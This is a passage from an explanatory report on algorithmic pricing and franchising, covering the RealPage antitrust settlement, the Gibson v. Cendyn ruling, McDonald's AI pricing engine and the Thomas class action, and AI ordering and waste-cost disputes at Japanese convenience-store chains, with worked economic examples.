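| Floor and ceiling | Let prices fall below the floor by the same percentage as they may exceed the ceiling, with the landlord choosing the percentage | Rents that rise more easily than they fall |
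| Occupancy rules | Keep rivals' data out of the sold-out guardrail, and never artificially reduce the target number of leases | Rivals' data or artificial scarcity pushing up rents |
| Acceptance | Let each landlord configure automatic acceptance, and neither obstruct refusals nor reward acceptance | Pressure to follow the recommendation |
| Contact between landlords | Run no new surveys of rivals, and keep confidential data and pricing strategy out of meetings | People passing on what the software may not |

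The age limit is based on how long leases last. Only about 7% of US leases run for more than 12 months, so the settlement treats data at least 16 months old as no longer coming from an active lease. RealPage also may not train its models on confidential rents, except for renewal offers in the one model that requires them.

There are two exceptions for live recommendations. If a building has less than two years of history and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use data from another owner's building, but only one in a different metropolitan area. It may also make limited use of survey data collected before 30 September 2024.

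A monitor chosen by the department and paid by RealPage will check that the company complies. The monitor can interview employees, collect documents and report to the government every year. The government can also inspect the software's code. The monitor's appointment lasts three years, and the department can extend it by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government may end it after four, so the restrictions could continue for years without a monitor.

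Critics doubt these terms are enough. One told Common Dreams, in *'Terrible for Renters'* (2025), that the settlement "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing". In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asks how much owner-entered data RealPage may still use for live recommendations, and why the government accepts that use of competitors' data. It also asks how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules.

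The question about common rules is harder to answer. In the two-seller market, a program can recommend 7 without current data from the rival, as long as it assumes that a price increase loses one sale instead of two. It could derive that assumption from old, nationwide data. The settlement restricts the data, but none of the terms the department describes specifies whose profit the software may maximise. Some state laws on common pricing algorithms try to close this gap. The government also has five years to ask the court for further measures if the judgment proves inadequate.

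RealPage agreed to follow the terms while the court considered them. Greystar, the largest US apartment manager, had agreed in August 2025 to stop using software that relies on competitors' sensitive data, according to the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment and Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). Other landlords have settled since, including Willow Bridge in July 2026.

The states are still pursuing RealPage. In September 2026 they asked the court to reject its argument that the federal settlement had made their claims pointless, as Law360 reported in *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. A judge has cancelled the trial planned for March 2027 in the District of Columbia's separate case, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

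Renters sued RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators in 2022 and 2023. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants deny wrongdoing. The settlements cover tenants over seven years, but the total equals only about three and a half months of extra rent at the rate Calder-Wang and Kim estimated for 2019.

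### Gibson v. Cendyn: a shared program without shared data

Guests of several Las Vegas hotels brought a similar case and lost. They claimed that the hotels' use of the same pricing software had raised room rates. One defendant, Rainmaker, had sold LRO to RealPage.

Inside Class Actions (2025) describes the guests' two theories. One was that the hotels had conspired with each other to charge what the software recommended, which would be illegal per se. The other was that each hotel's separate licence with the software company restrained trade, which a court would judge under the rule of reason. A Nevada court dismissed both, and the guests dropped the conspiracy claim on appeal.

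In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit therefore considered only the licences. It held that neither their terms nor the way they operated restrained competition. Several competitors may choose the same supplier, and a later rise in prices does not by itself make those contracts unlawful. The court refused to rehear the case in December 2025, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*.

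The hotels had bought their licences independently. The guests did not argue on appeal that the software used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, whereas the government alleged that RealPage's software did this with landlords' data. That factual difference is also likely to matter in the lawsuit over McDonald's pricing engine.

*Gibson* binds only federal courts in the western states, while the main RealPage cases are in North Carolina and Tennessee. Baker McKenzie contrasts it with the Justice Department's tougher position and expects that appeals courts may come to disagree. But if RealPage's software now works as the settlement requires, its customers will be much more like the Las Vegas hotels, which were competitors using the same program without access to each other's current data. Under *Gibson*, tenants would then find it hard to challenge the landlords' licences, even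 if the program still recommended rents above the competitive level.

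## McDonald's: recommended prices for independent franchisees

Unlike RealPage, which had few ways to influence landlords beyond the software it sold them, McDonald's has several other ways to influence the restaurant owners who use its pricing engine. It owns the brand, takes a share of every sale and decides who may open another restaurant or renew a franchise. Independent franchisees own about 95% of its roughly 14,000 US restaurants, and the company runs the rest.

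Much of what outsiders know about the engine comes from a Reuters investigation by Waylon Cunningham, published on 29 September 2026 and also carried by IT Brief New Zealand as *Inside McDonald's push to have AI price your Big Mac* (2026). Reuters interviewed nine people with first-hand knowledge of the company's strategy and looked at screenshots of the engine from August. McDonald's called the reporting "speculative and uninformed", although its executives had described the same tool to investors in similar terms.

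### From the till to a recommended price

The engine is a recommendation tool. In outline it works like this:

1. Each restaurant's tills send its sales data to McDonald's. Franchisees have to use the system that does this, according to a class action that Richards (2026) summarises in *McDonald's class action alleges company used AI to fix franchise menu prices*.
2. Machine-learning models analyse millions of transactions a day from across the chain.
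3. The engine rates how strongly a restaurant's customers react to price. One screen read "Your restaurant is showing MEDIUM SENSITIVITY to Price", based partly on "customer willingness to pay in your area".
4. It adds prices from the online menus of nearby competitors such as Wendy's and Burger King. Both chains told Reuters that they do not use AI in pricing.
5. It produces what the company calls "the optimal price" for each item at each restaurant, down to the discounted coffee for seniors.
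6. The owner decides what to charge, and McDonald's keeps a detailed record of departures from the recommendations.

The pooled sales data are more sensitive than competitors' menu prices, which are public and easy to collect. An owner can see what the McDonald's across town charges for a Big Mac, but not how many it sells at that price. If the engine learns from those sales, the owner benefits from the figures without seeing them.

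"Optimal" could mean best for the owner's profit, the restaurant's revenue or the whole chain's revenue. These goals can lead to quite different prices, and McDonald's public descriptions of the engine do not make clear which one the company means.

Three franchisees told Reuters that the engine had widened price differences between restaurants, even within one area. In September Reuters found a Big Mac at $5.69 in one Fresno restaurant and $6.89 in another two miles away, but could not establish whether the engine caused the gap. McDonald's runs both restaurants, so this pair is not evidence of how independent owners treat the recommendations. The company replied that costs vary and that restaurants a few miles apart can be in different markets.

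### How free owners are to refuse

McDonald's says that its franchisees set their own prices and that the engine is "a tool, not a mandate". A spokesman told the Associated Press that the company has no way to affect a restaurant's menu prices (ABC News, *McDonald's sued over AI tool that recommends prices to US franchisees*, 2026). The company also says that its tools do not automate pricing, which would be a real difference from RealPage, whose customers could choose to accept recommended prices automatically. Owners also discuss prices with outside consultants, though McDonald's approves the consultants.

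The company influences owners through its performance reviews. In December 2025 it announced a new standard on value, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Reviewers consider an owner's use of the pricing tools, work with the consultants, support for promotions and business results, and they allow for local circumstances, according to Restaurant Business' *McDonald's is making value part of its franchise standards*. Review scores help decide whether an owner may expand or renew. An owner who keeps falling short could lose the franchise, according to a CNBC report in News Quantified's *McDonald’s will assess if franchisees are offering value for customers*.

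McDonald's says in its *Supplemental Information on Global Franchising Standards Update* that it will "holistically assess the outcomes" of pricing decisions that remain the franchisees' own. An internal message seen by Reuters requires owners to be "constructively engaging with McDonald's approved Pricing Consultant and Tools". Read literally, that would let an owner study every recommendation, discuss it with the consultant and reject it. But an owner with a renewal coming up might be reluctant to do so, in case it hurt their chances of renewal.

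Five owners told Reuters that the company had pressured them to use the tools. That is a small number for a chain of this size, and pressure to use a tool is not quite the same as pressure to accept its prices. A remark by the chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, is stronger evidence that the prices are more than suggestions. In August 2026 he told investors that "pricing non-compliance" counts in franchisee reviews, according to *Reinventing the McRipoff* (2026), a critique by Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group that wants McDonald's to scrap the engine.

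Still, many owners refused a menu that headquarters badly wanted. In April 2026 McDonald's introduced a menu of ten items for under $3. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that Scott Rodrick, a franchisee in California, praised it and said it had broad support among owners. Kempczinski told investors that only about 60% of US restaurants offered it by August, and that it was "not something that we just flip the switch on". Zacks puts the share that followed the recommended prices at 60–65%, and Fortune (2026) links the refusals to fears of lower margins.

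US sales at comparable restaurants grew by only 0.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The chief financial officer, Ian Borden, attributed about two-thirds of the shortfall in customer visits to problems with value offers, including the patchy adoption of this menu and a cut in digital discounts, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *麥當勞 (MCD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

Owners' refusals to charge less are the best evidence for McDonald's claim that owners are free to decide, but they don't show that owners would also have rejected advice to charge more. Some franchisees told Reuters that the engine recommended large increases during the pandemic and the inflation that followed. Executives described franchisees' adoption of the recommendations as "very strong" in October 2022 and "high" in December 2023, according to Groundwork Collaborative. This contrast fits what the franchise fee would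 lead one to expect, though the comparison is rough because a national value menu differs from item-by-item advice and the executives gave no numbers.

### Two best prices for one restaurant

McDonald's headquarters makes most of its money from a percentage of its franchisees' revenue, whatever profit the individual restaurants make. Suppose a restaurant sells

100 − 10 × price

burgers an hour. Each burger costs the franchisee 3, and the franchisor takes 15% of revenue.

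The franchisor wants the highest revenue, price × (100 − 10 × price), and gets it at a price of 5. The franchisee keeps 85% of the price and pays the cost of 3, so it earns

(0.85 × price − 3) × (100 − 10 × price)

which is highest at a price of about 6.76.

| Price | Burgers sold | Revenue | Franchisor's fee | Franchisee's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 50 | 250 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 6.50 | 35 | 227.5 | 34.1 | 88.4 |
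| 6.76 | 32.4 | 218.9 | 32.8 | 89.0 |

A single company that owned both the brand and the restaurant would charge 6.50, the price that maximizes their combined income, at 122.5. The franchisee charges a little more because the fee acts as a tax on sales. It keeps 85% of the price, so it has to charge at least 3.53 to cover a cost of 3.

Customers and the franchisor would both gain from a lower price here. If the price falls 26%, from 6.76 to 5, customers buy 55% more. The franchisor gains 4.7, but the franchisee loses 26.5, or about 30% of its income. Insisting on 5 would bring the franchisor a small gain and risk driving its franchisees out of business, so it will probably settle for a smaller price cut.

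McDonald's has a particular reason for restraint now, because it needs its franchisees to help carry out a large remodelling programme. The cost surprised the franchisees, according to Littman (2026) in *McDonald’s navigates pushback over Next initiatives*.

The example fits the dispute between McDonald's and its franchisees fairly well. Reuters reports that in recent months the engine has recommended more conservative prices, including some cuts, and that franchisees have objected. Restaurant Business likewise describes the value standard as an attempt to stop franchisees from raising prices too aggressively. If this were the whole story, a customer suing over high prices would have a complaint against the franchisees rather than McDonald's.

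### When the neighbour is another McDonald's

Now suppose a second owner opens an outlet of the same brand nearby. As long as both charge the same price, each still sells 100 − 10 × price. If their prices differ, customers move to the cheaper outlet, and each sells

100 − 10 × (own price) − 60 × (own price − neighbour's price)

An owner who raises its price by 0.10 now loses seven sales, six of them to the neighbour. The two owners therefore undercut each other until the price falls to 4.34, the competitive price in this market.

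The franchisor collects the same fee whichever outlet makes a sale, so its best common price is still 5. A tool that maximised revenue across the network would therefore recommend an increase to these owners, but a cut to an owner with no neighbour.

The number 60 measures how readily customers switch between the outlets, and the direction of the recommendation depends on it:

| Sales that move to the neighbour per 0.10 price difference | Price if the owners compete | Price that maximises network revenue |
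|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.76 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 5.69 | 5.00 |
| 2.4 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 4.34 | 5.00 |

In the last row, both outlets raise their price from 4.34 to 5, so customers pay 15% more. The franchisor's fee per outlet rises from 36.8 to 37.5, and each owner's income rises from 38.9 to 62.5. Since the owners gain far more than the franchisor, one might expect them to raise prices without being persuaded.

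However, each owner would earn even more, 71.0, by cutting its price to 4.62 while the neighbour stays at 5. Pressure from headquarters could keep both of them at 5, and a detailed record of deviations would quickly reveal an undercut. Reports of pressure are therefore compatible with both effects.

McDonald's probably has restaurants in every row of that table. The same pricing engine, with the same objective, could lower prices at an isolated restaurant beside a motorway and raise them in a suburb where three owners compete. A national average would not show either change.

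### Evidence that would tell the effects apart

The most direct evidence is what the engine is designed to maximize and how it estimates lost sales. If it ignores sales that a restaurant would lose to other McDonald's restaurants, it is optimizing for the network as a whole, and its recommendations will weaken competition between owners. Lawyers could establish this from the code and the training data.

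McDonald's record of deviations from the recommended prices would be almost as useful. If headquarters mostly contacts owners who charge more than the engine recommends, it is holding prices down. Calls to owners who charge less would badly damage its case. The five owners' complaints would be much easier to interpret if the public knew whether those owners had charged more or less than recommended.

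Economists could test whether the pricing tool discourages undercutting by comparing restaurants according to who owns the nearest McDonald's. An owner of two neighbouring restaurants already has no reason to make them undercut each other, so a tool that discourages undercutting should have little effect on their prices. It should raise prices where the neighbouring restaurant belongs to someone else. Assad and colleagues made a similar comparison between German petrol stations with and without rivals.

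Another check is how recommended prices respond to costs, because a tool that maximised revenue alone would not take food costs into account. If the cost in the example rises from 3 to 4, the owner's preferred price rises from 6.76 to 7.35, but the franchisor's stays at 5. The large increases that franchisees remember from the inflation years therefore suggest either that customers had become willing to pay more or that the engine gave some weight to owners' profits.

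Executives' remarks give some support to the first possibility. In December 2023 Jill McDonald, who ran the company's international operated markets, told investors that it was "optimizing price and limiting customer resistance" at individual restaurants, as quoted by Groundwork Collaborative. Any single seller would normally try to find out where customers will accept a higher price. The remark shows that the company was using the tools to find room to raise prices, but not that the tools discouraged owners from competing, and she was responsible only for markets outside the United States.

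Average McDonald's menu prices rose about 40% between 2019 and 2024. The company attributes this to a 40% increase in the cost of labour, packaging and food (Fortune, 2025). Those costs would have pushed prices up even without a pricing engine, so the rise is weak evidence by itself that the engine increased prices.

### The $18 meal

One restaurant's price has already led to a dispute over who set it. In 2023, a post about a Big Mac meal that cost about $18 at a Connecticut service stop spread widely online. McDonald's later called the price an "exception" and pointed out that franchisees set prices at nearly all US restaurants, according to Fortune (2025).

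The restaurant's owner, George Michell, says in a lawsuit that McDonald's pricing tools had suggested roughly that price. Reuters could not independently establish what the tools had recommended. Michell's main allegation in the suit is that McDonald's tried to push him out of the system for discriminatory reasons. McDonald's disputes this and says that he repeatedly breached his franchise agreements. Courts have dismissed claims related to breach of contract by McDonald's, but the case continues.

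Michell's account is plausible. Drivers at a motorway stop have few alternatives, and he said in a filing that the price "caused no loss of sales". A tool that estimated local willingness to pay would tend to recommend high prices in such places. If it did so here, McDonald's publicly held a franchisee responsible for following the tool's recommendation. The engine's log for that restaurant should show whether it recommended the price, so owners have good reason to keep a copy of every recommendation.

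The episode also supports McDonald's argument for supervising prices. The $18 meal may have been profitable for Michell but driven away other owners' customers by making McDonald's seem expensive. A tool that evaluates each restaurant separately will not detect that loss. McDonald's defended the value standard in a statement quoted in Tasting Table's *The Subtle Price Change You May Notice At McDonald's In 2026*, saying it has a responsibility to protect the brand for the benefit of all its owners.

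### *Thomas v. McDonald's*

On 2 October 2026, three days after the Reuters report, Michael Thomas of DeKalb, Illinois, sued McDonald's in federal court in Chicago. He is a regular customer who had noticed that nearby restaurants charged different prices for the same items. He wants to represent everyone in the United States who has bought food at a McDonald's, with a separate group for Illinois.

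The complaint, as Richards summarises it, says McDonald's gives its franchisees no exclusive territories, so they compete with each other and with company-run restaurants. The engine allegedly uses franchisees' confidential sales data to coordinate prices that they should set independently. That would make McDonald's the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement and, in some towns, also a competitor. BNN Bloomberg's *McDonald’s hit with U.S. class action alleging AI-powered menu price-fixing* (2026) describes the alleged arrangement as a conspiracy between the company and its franchisees.

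Thomas makes two claims under the Sherman Act, one for price-fixing and one for the exchange of sales information, and two under Illinois antitrust and consumer law. He asks for triple damages, refunds of the money McDonald's allegedly gained, legal fees and an order ending the arrangement. McDonald's says the suit is full of inaccuracies and that the company will defend itself vigorously.

One allegation that Reuters did not report is that the engine suggests raising an item's price once at least 30% of stores have done so. If those stores are spread across the country, their increases may simply reflect higher beef prices, and the rule would be a crude way to keep up with costs. But if they are nearby, the rule would be much closer to coordination, because an owner who follows it raises the price when neighbours already have, and so loses fewer customers to them.

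Other parts of the complaint are weaker. It links the 40% rise in prices to the rollout of the tool after McDonald's bought the AI company Dynamic Yield for $300 million in 2019. But McDonald's told the Associated Press that it had used an AI-enhanced pricing tool for more than a decade. If so, the tool was in place well before the rise began, and the plaintiffs will have to show what changed. The price differences Thomas noticed don't help either side much, because a chain can coordinate prices without charging the same price everywhere.

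### What the law allows inside a franchise

US law gives a franchisor considerable freedom over its franchisees' prices. In *State Oil Co. v. Khan* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a supplier's cap on a dealer's prices falls under the rule of reason. It applied the same rule to minimum prices in *Leegin Creative Leather Products v. PSKS* (2007). McDonald's could therefore openly set a maximum price for a Big Mac and have a fair chance of defending it. Its value standard, which mostly pushes prices down, is relatively easy to defend.

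Under the rule of reason, Thomas would have to show harm in a properly defined market. That is a serious obstacle, because a customer who finds McDonald's too expensive can go to Burger King. His lawyers would prefer the per se rule, which requires an agreement among competitors.

Daniel Francis, who teaches antitrust law at New York University, doubts that McDonald's branches are competitors who could agree on prices. He told Reuters that they are "just not competing with each other in any plausible sense" because they compete against other chains, and that an algorithm does not change this (Claims Journal, *AI Pricing Lawsuit Against McDonald's Raises New Antitrust Questions*, 2026). He thinks a key question will be how independently the franchisees set prices.

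The legal terms of McDonald's own pricing portal are less categorical, warning that franchisees who use it risk antitrust scrutiny because restaurant owners "may be competitors". The warning shows that the company had considered the risk, but it is not an admission, since careful lawyers warn about many things that never happen.

Francis's claim can also be tested. If a price cut at one McDonald's reduces sales at a nearby one with a different owner, the two compete even though they share a brand. McDonald's has the transaction data to check this, and Thomas's lawyers will presumably ask for them. The answer is likely to differ from town to town, which would make it harder to treat every customer in the country as one class.

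McDonald's may also argue that it and its franchisees are a single firm, which cannot conspire with itself. In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court applied that principle to a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), it refused to extend the principle to football teams that licensed their logos jointly, because the teams were separate businesses with separate interests. Franchisees who invest their own money and keep their own profits seem closer to the teams than to a wholly owned subsidiary. The argument still has some support, because in 1993 the Ninth Circuit treated the burger chain Jack in the Box and one of its franchisees as a single enterprise.

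The more McDonald's relies on its main defence, that franchisees are independent and set their own prices, the harder it would be to present the chain as one firm. The company has told the public for years that franchisees have this independence. Thomas has a similar difficulty, because proof that headquarters dictates prices would help to show that owners gave in to it but would also make the arrangement look like an ordinary vertical restraint.

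Workers raised related questions when they challenged a clause in McDonald's franchise agreements that stopped restaurants from hiring each other's staff. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Chicago revived their suit, holding that they had alleged a restraint between competitors, but left open whether the clause was a legitimate part of the franchise. In 2024 the trial judge was still considering which legal standard applied, and McDonald's resolved the case in January 2026, according to Law360's *Deslandes v. McDonald's USA, LLC et al*. The appeals court's decision binds the judge hearing Thomas's case and makes it less likely that the case will be dismissed early on the ground that franchisees never compete, although restaurants that compete for workers do not necessarily compete for customers.

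Even if the owners are competitors, Thomas must show that they agreed with each other. An owner who accepts a recommendation to keep headquarters happy has arguably made an agreement with McDonald's, but not with other owners. Proof of pressure from headquarters is therefore not enough. The plaintiffs also need evidence that owners went along because they expected others to do the same, such as messages between franchisees or assurances from headquarters that neighbouring owners were complying.

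The claim about exchanging information avoids part of this problem. If the franchise contract makes owners send their sales data to McDonald's, nobody can seriously dispute that they agreed to it. But US courts generally judge such exchanges under the rule of reason, so a plaintiff would still have to prove harm in a wider market, which is difficult.

Appeals courts have treated shared pricing software inconsistently. McDonald's can cite *Gibson* in its favour, although Thomas does allege that the engine pools confidential data. Claims Journal reports that in July 2026 the Third Circuit reinstated a suit against Atlantic City casino-hotels, observing that algorithms can now overcome the limits on communication that once made collusion difficult. Neither decision binds a court in Chicago. California specifically prohibits coercing a business to adopt an algorithm's price, but Thomas has sued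 under federal and Illinois law.

Thomas's suit appears to be the first to claim that franchises of a single brand misused shared pricing technology, according to Claims Journal. As of 7 October 2026, the parties had not settled and the court had not certified a class. Yum Brands, which owns KFC and Taco Bell, has reason to follow the case because it is also turning to AI for help with pricing. The antitrust lawyer Jeffrey Shinder, who is not involved in the suit, expects more cases over algorithmic prices.

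## Convenience-store chains: automated ordering and the franchisor's responsibility

McDonald's recommends prices to its franchisees. Japanese convenience-store chains also recommend how much fresh food to buy. An owner soon finds out whether the advice was good, because the store has to throw away unsold lunch boxes and sandwiches.

### From a forecast to an order

Lawson, one of the largest chains, uses a system called AI.CO that recommends how many of each product to order and how many to mark down, according to Lawson's *食品ロス削減・リサイクルに向けた取組*, an information sheet on the farm ministry's website. The trade association NACS reports in *Japan's Lawson Banks on AI and Robotics in Pilot Store* that all Lawson stores now have software that forecasts local demand and recommends orders.

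The Japan Times (2022) described how a Lawson branch in Tokyo marked down products. At about 3 p.m. the store's computer listed which products to discount and by how much. A manager then printed the price tags and stuck them on. Only one of the eight sandwiches on the shelf got a discount. It was close to its use-by time and was marked down by ¥20.

NACS's *Japanese C-Stores Use AI to Combat Food Waste, Boost Sales* describes how a supermarket system calculates discounts. At 5 p.m. the system predicted that 18 omelettes would sell by closing time at 11 p.m. An employee counted 24 and entered that number, and the system took 10% off all 24.

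Seven-Eleven Japan's AI ordering system also proposes quantities for the store to confirm. The chain has moved to a cloud-based store system that it developed with the electronics company NEC, according to *NEC BluStellar Scenario Case Study*. In *老舗コンビニエンス ストアの変革*, Shinozawa, a manager on the project, presents AI as part of a wider change in how store staff work.

Formally, these tools only recommend orders, and the owner can order something else. The program's definition of a good order matters most to the owner, because an order that keeps the shelves full may be a poor one for an owner who pays for the waste.

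### Who pays for an unsold lunch box

Many Japanese chains charge franchisees a royalty set as a percentage of gross profit, which they calculate as sales minus the cost of the goods actually sold. The cost of discarded food is not deducted, so it does not reduce the royalty. Japan's Supreme Court accepted Seven-Eleven's use of this formula in 2007, but franchisees continued to bear the cost of waste and resent it, according to the legal scholar Kimura in *フランチャイズ契約における廃棄ロスとチャージ，そして見切り販売制限 ⑶*.

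Seven-Eleven Japan's president, Ryuichi Isaka, argued in 2009 that sharing gross profit was much fairer than taking a percentage of sales. He had a point about prices, because a percentage-of-sales fee like McDonald's makes the franchisor prefer a lower price than the owner does. Two parties who split the margin on each sale will broadly want the same price, but they will disagree about how much to order.

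Suppose a lunch box costs the store ¥280 and sells for ¥500. The franchisor takes half of the ¥220 margin, and the owner pays for all the unsold boxes. Daily demand is equally likely to be any number from 11 to 20. The fourteenth box sells on seven days in ten, so it earns the owner an average of ¥77 in margin but costs ¥84 in waste. The owner therefore orders only 13. The franchisor also earns an average of ¥77 from the fourteenth box, with no waste to pay for, so it gains from every extra box up to the twentieth.

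| Boxes ordered | Average sold | Average thrown away | Franchisor's royalty | Owner's income | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12.7 | 0.3 | ¥1,397 | ¥1,313 | ¥2,710 |
| 15 | 14.0 | 1.0 | ¥1,540 | ¥1,260 | ¥2,800 |
| 18 | 15.2 | 2.8 | ¥1,672 | ¥888 | ¥2,560 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 4.5 | ¥1,705 | ¥445 | ¥2,150 |

Raising the order from 13 boxes to 20 increases the royalty by 22% and cuts the owner's income by two-thirds. But a head office that asks for bigger orders is not always exploiting its franchisees, because the combined income of the head office and the owner is highest at 15 boxes, and customers find more on the shelf than at 13.

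The simplest remedy is to share the waste as well as the margin. If the franchisor paid half the cost of unsold boxes, both sides would want to order 15. A smaller contribution helps less. If the franchisor paid 15%, the share Seven-Eleven began to pay in 2009, the owner would order 14 and the franchisor would prefer 18. FamilyMart introduced a subsidy for discarded food in September 2016, as Kimura describes in *コンビニフランチャイズ本部による廃棄ロス助成金制度の批判的検討*.

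Waste is a large cost for real stores too. In early 2020 the Japan Fair Trade Commission surveyed all 57,524 franchised stores of the eight largest chains and got replies from 21% of them. The summary, *コンビニエンスストア本部と加盟店との取引等に関する実態調査報告書（概要）* (2020), gives median annual sales of ¥186 million and a royalty of ¥28.9 million, about half the gross profit. Discarded food cost ¥4.7 million, and the owner was left with ¥5.9 million. Each figure is a separate median, so together they do not describe an actual store, but they suggest that a modest error in orders can greatly affect an owner's income.

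### The 2009 order against Seven-Eleven

Owners can also reduce waste by discounting food before it expires. Suppose the owner in the example cuts the price to ¥400. If the box would otherwise have been thrown away, each side earns ¥60 and the owner also recovers the ¥280 the box cost. If the buyer would have paid the full ¥500, each side loses ¥50. The owner gains unless more than 87% of buyers would have paid full price, while the franchisor gains only if fewer than 55% would have. A franchisor may therefore want to stop discounts that would help the owner.

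Seven-Eleven Japan stopped its stores from discounting food close to expiry. It required them to take the food off the shelves two hours before it expired and throw it away, The Japan Times (2009) reported. Convenience stores had largely avoided fierce price competition until then, according to International Business Times' *Japan's 7-Eleven says may contest regulatory rebuke*, which gave the company another reason to oppose discounts.

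On 22 June 2009 the commission ordered Seven-Eleven to stop pressing store owners not to discount perishable food. *Convenience Store Franchisor Breached Anti-monopoly Act* (2009), by the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, explains that the franchise contract gave each owner sole discretion over prices. But the company's field counsellors, who advised the stores, had told owners not to discount this food, and district managers had hinted that those who continued could lose their contracts. The commission held that Seven-Eleven had abused its superior bargaining position, because small retailers with 15-year contracts in practice had to follow its instructions.

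The company had to end the practice, train its staff, prepare guidance on discounting and have its legal department audit compliance. It said it had never entirely prohibited discounts, but it accepted the order in August. Its new rules let stores start discounting an hour before the sell-by time and made owners bear any loss on sales below cost, according to The Japan Times (2009). Even then, an owner who sold the ¥280 lunch box for ¥200 would lose ¥80, instead of losing ¥280 by throwing it away.

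The order did not depend on an agreement between competitors or on proof that customers had paid more. It protected the owner directly, which US competition law rarely does.

### What the rules imply for automated orders

Eleven years later, 88% of the owners who answered the commission's survey said nobody had restricted their discounting in the previous three years. But only 30% ever discounted fresh food, and several said the discounting procedure was so slow that most stores could not use it.

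Ordering was the bigger complaint, with 47.5% of the owners saying head office had forced them to order more than they needed. A quarter said a field adviser had placed orders without their permission, and another 19% said they had found unwanted orders prepared in the system but not yet sent. Many who gave in feared trouble when their contract came up for renewal. Owners with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, but the complaints still cover several thousand stores.

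Since the commission amended its franchise guidelines in April 2021, a head office that places orders in a franchisee's name against the franchisee's wishes may be abusing its superior bargaining position, as Hara and Haraguchi explain in *Competition Law Legal Update* (2021). The commission was responding to advisers who placed orders by hand, but the franchisee suffers the same loss if a program places them.

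It is hard to decide which automatic orders reflect the owner's wishes. An owner who switches on automatic ordering has agreed to some orders, but perhaps not to 20 lunch boxes on a rainy day. A head office would have a good defence if the owner could set limits, change any order in seconds and turn the feature off without affecting contract renewal, but a poor one if the owner had to justify each change to an adviser.

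Under the guidelines, a head office also risks breaking the law if it makes a store buy more than it needs for its actual sales and refuses to take the surplus back. Software makes this easier to investigate, because an ordering program usually has a target for how often a product may run out. In the example, a program set to let lunch boxes run out on no more than one day in five would order 18. This would cost the owner about a third of the income from lunch boxes, even though the target sounds reasonable. An investigator could ask who chose the target and whether the owner could change it.

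The amended guidelines recommend a system that lets owners mark down prices flexibly. A computer that lists the discounts and prints the tags could fix the slow procedures. But if it printed tags only for the discounts it recommended, it would bring back much of the restriction that the commission banned in 2009.

### Sites, applicants, staff and inspections

Franchisors are automating other decisions too, though much of the published evidence comes from companies that sell or promote the tools. *Practical Application of Artificial Intelligence in a Franchise System* (Salter, Teza and colleagues, 2025) collects examples for the International Franchise Association, the industry's main US body. The table adds two convenience-store examples, the hiring system in Blasinsky's *How 7-Eleven Empowers Store Teams With AI* (2026) and the stock system in InsiderPH's *Blue Yonder to modernize 7-Eleven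 PH supply chain with AI*.

| Decision | Example | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | Dogtopia, a dog-daycare chain, automates orders from sales data | In use, but with no published measure of the benefit |
| Stock | 7-Eleven in the Philippines hires Blue Yonder to modernise inventory | A signed contract and expected savings |
| Site choice | SiteZeus predicts sales and looks for gaps in the market | The supplier's description |
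| Applicants | Batteries Plus uses software to text people interested in a franchise | In use, with results from the supplier |
| Hiring | 7-Eleven Inc. replaces manual processes | In use, by the company's own account |
| Shifts | McDonald's and Yum Brands consider a "virtual manager" | Under exploration in 2025 |
| Equipment checks | McDonald's fits sensors that predict when fryers will fail | A rollout announced in 2025 |

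The most specific figures are for Batteries Plus, where the share of leads converted rose from 14% to 23% and the time from first contact to a signed agreement fell from 120 days to 76. We can't tell from a before-and-after comparison how much of this was due to the software, and a faster signature doesn't necessarily mean a better match. In the Japanese survey, 41% of owners said their sales or profits were worse than the chain had led them to expect. Salter and colleagues warn that a franchisor could face significant liability if its AI gives applicants misleading information.

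Software that picks sites for new shops can cause a less visible conflict between a chain and its franchisees. If a new shop sells 100 meals a day but takes 60 of those sales from an existing franchisee, the chain still sells 40 more meals a day, so a program that predicts the chain's total sales will still recommend the site. One Japanese owner reported that the chain had promised not to open another shop within 500 metres, then opened one 300 metres away.

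None of these systems decides whether to terminate a franchise, but the records that software keeps could influence the decision. For example, a low compliance score could lead to a bad review, and the review to a refusal to renew. To challenge that refusal, an owner would need access to the score and the data behind it.

### Contracts that leave owners less to decide

US franchise contracts already give head offices much of the authority they would need to make such software compulsory. Atz, Eliason and colleagues (2026), in *The Balance of Power in Franchising*, studied nearly 46,000 disclosure documents from about 4,500 chains between 2009 and 2024. Before applicants sign, US law requires the franchisor to give them one of these documents, which summarises the contract and the fees.

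The researchers wrote rules to detect more than 20 kinds of contract term from keywords and their context, and used language models to extract details such as the chain's name and the date. A research assistant who had not seen the rules classified a sample of 39 documents by hand and agreed with the software in 84% of cases. The researchers then revised the rules where the two disagreed.

Over the period, the share of chains granting exclusive territories fell from more than half to about 20%. Even those grants may offer little protection, because by the end almost every chain reserved a right to compete inside its franchisees' territories. The share requiring franchisees to hand over sales data rose from 70% to about 90%, and the share that could change the required product range during the contract rose from 50% to over 60%. The trends were at least as strong among chains present throughout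 the period, so the arrival of new chains with stricter contracts does not fully explain them.

Limits on pricing became much more common, but a chain counts as controlling prices even if it only requires outlets to honour its discounts or gift cards. Limits on sourcing had little room to become more common, because a chain counts as controlling supply if it restricts the source of a single input, and nearly all chains did that from the start.

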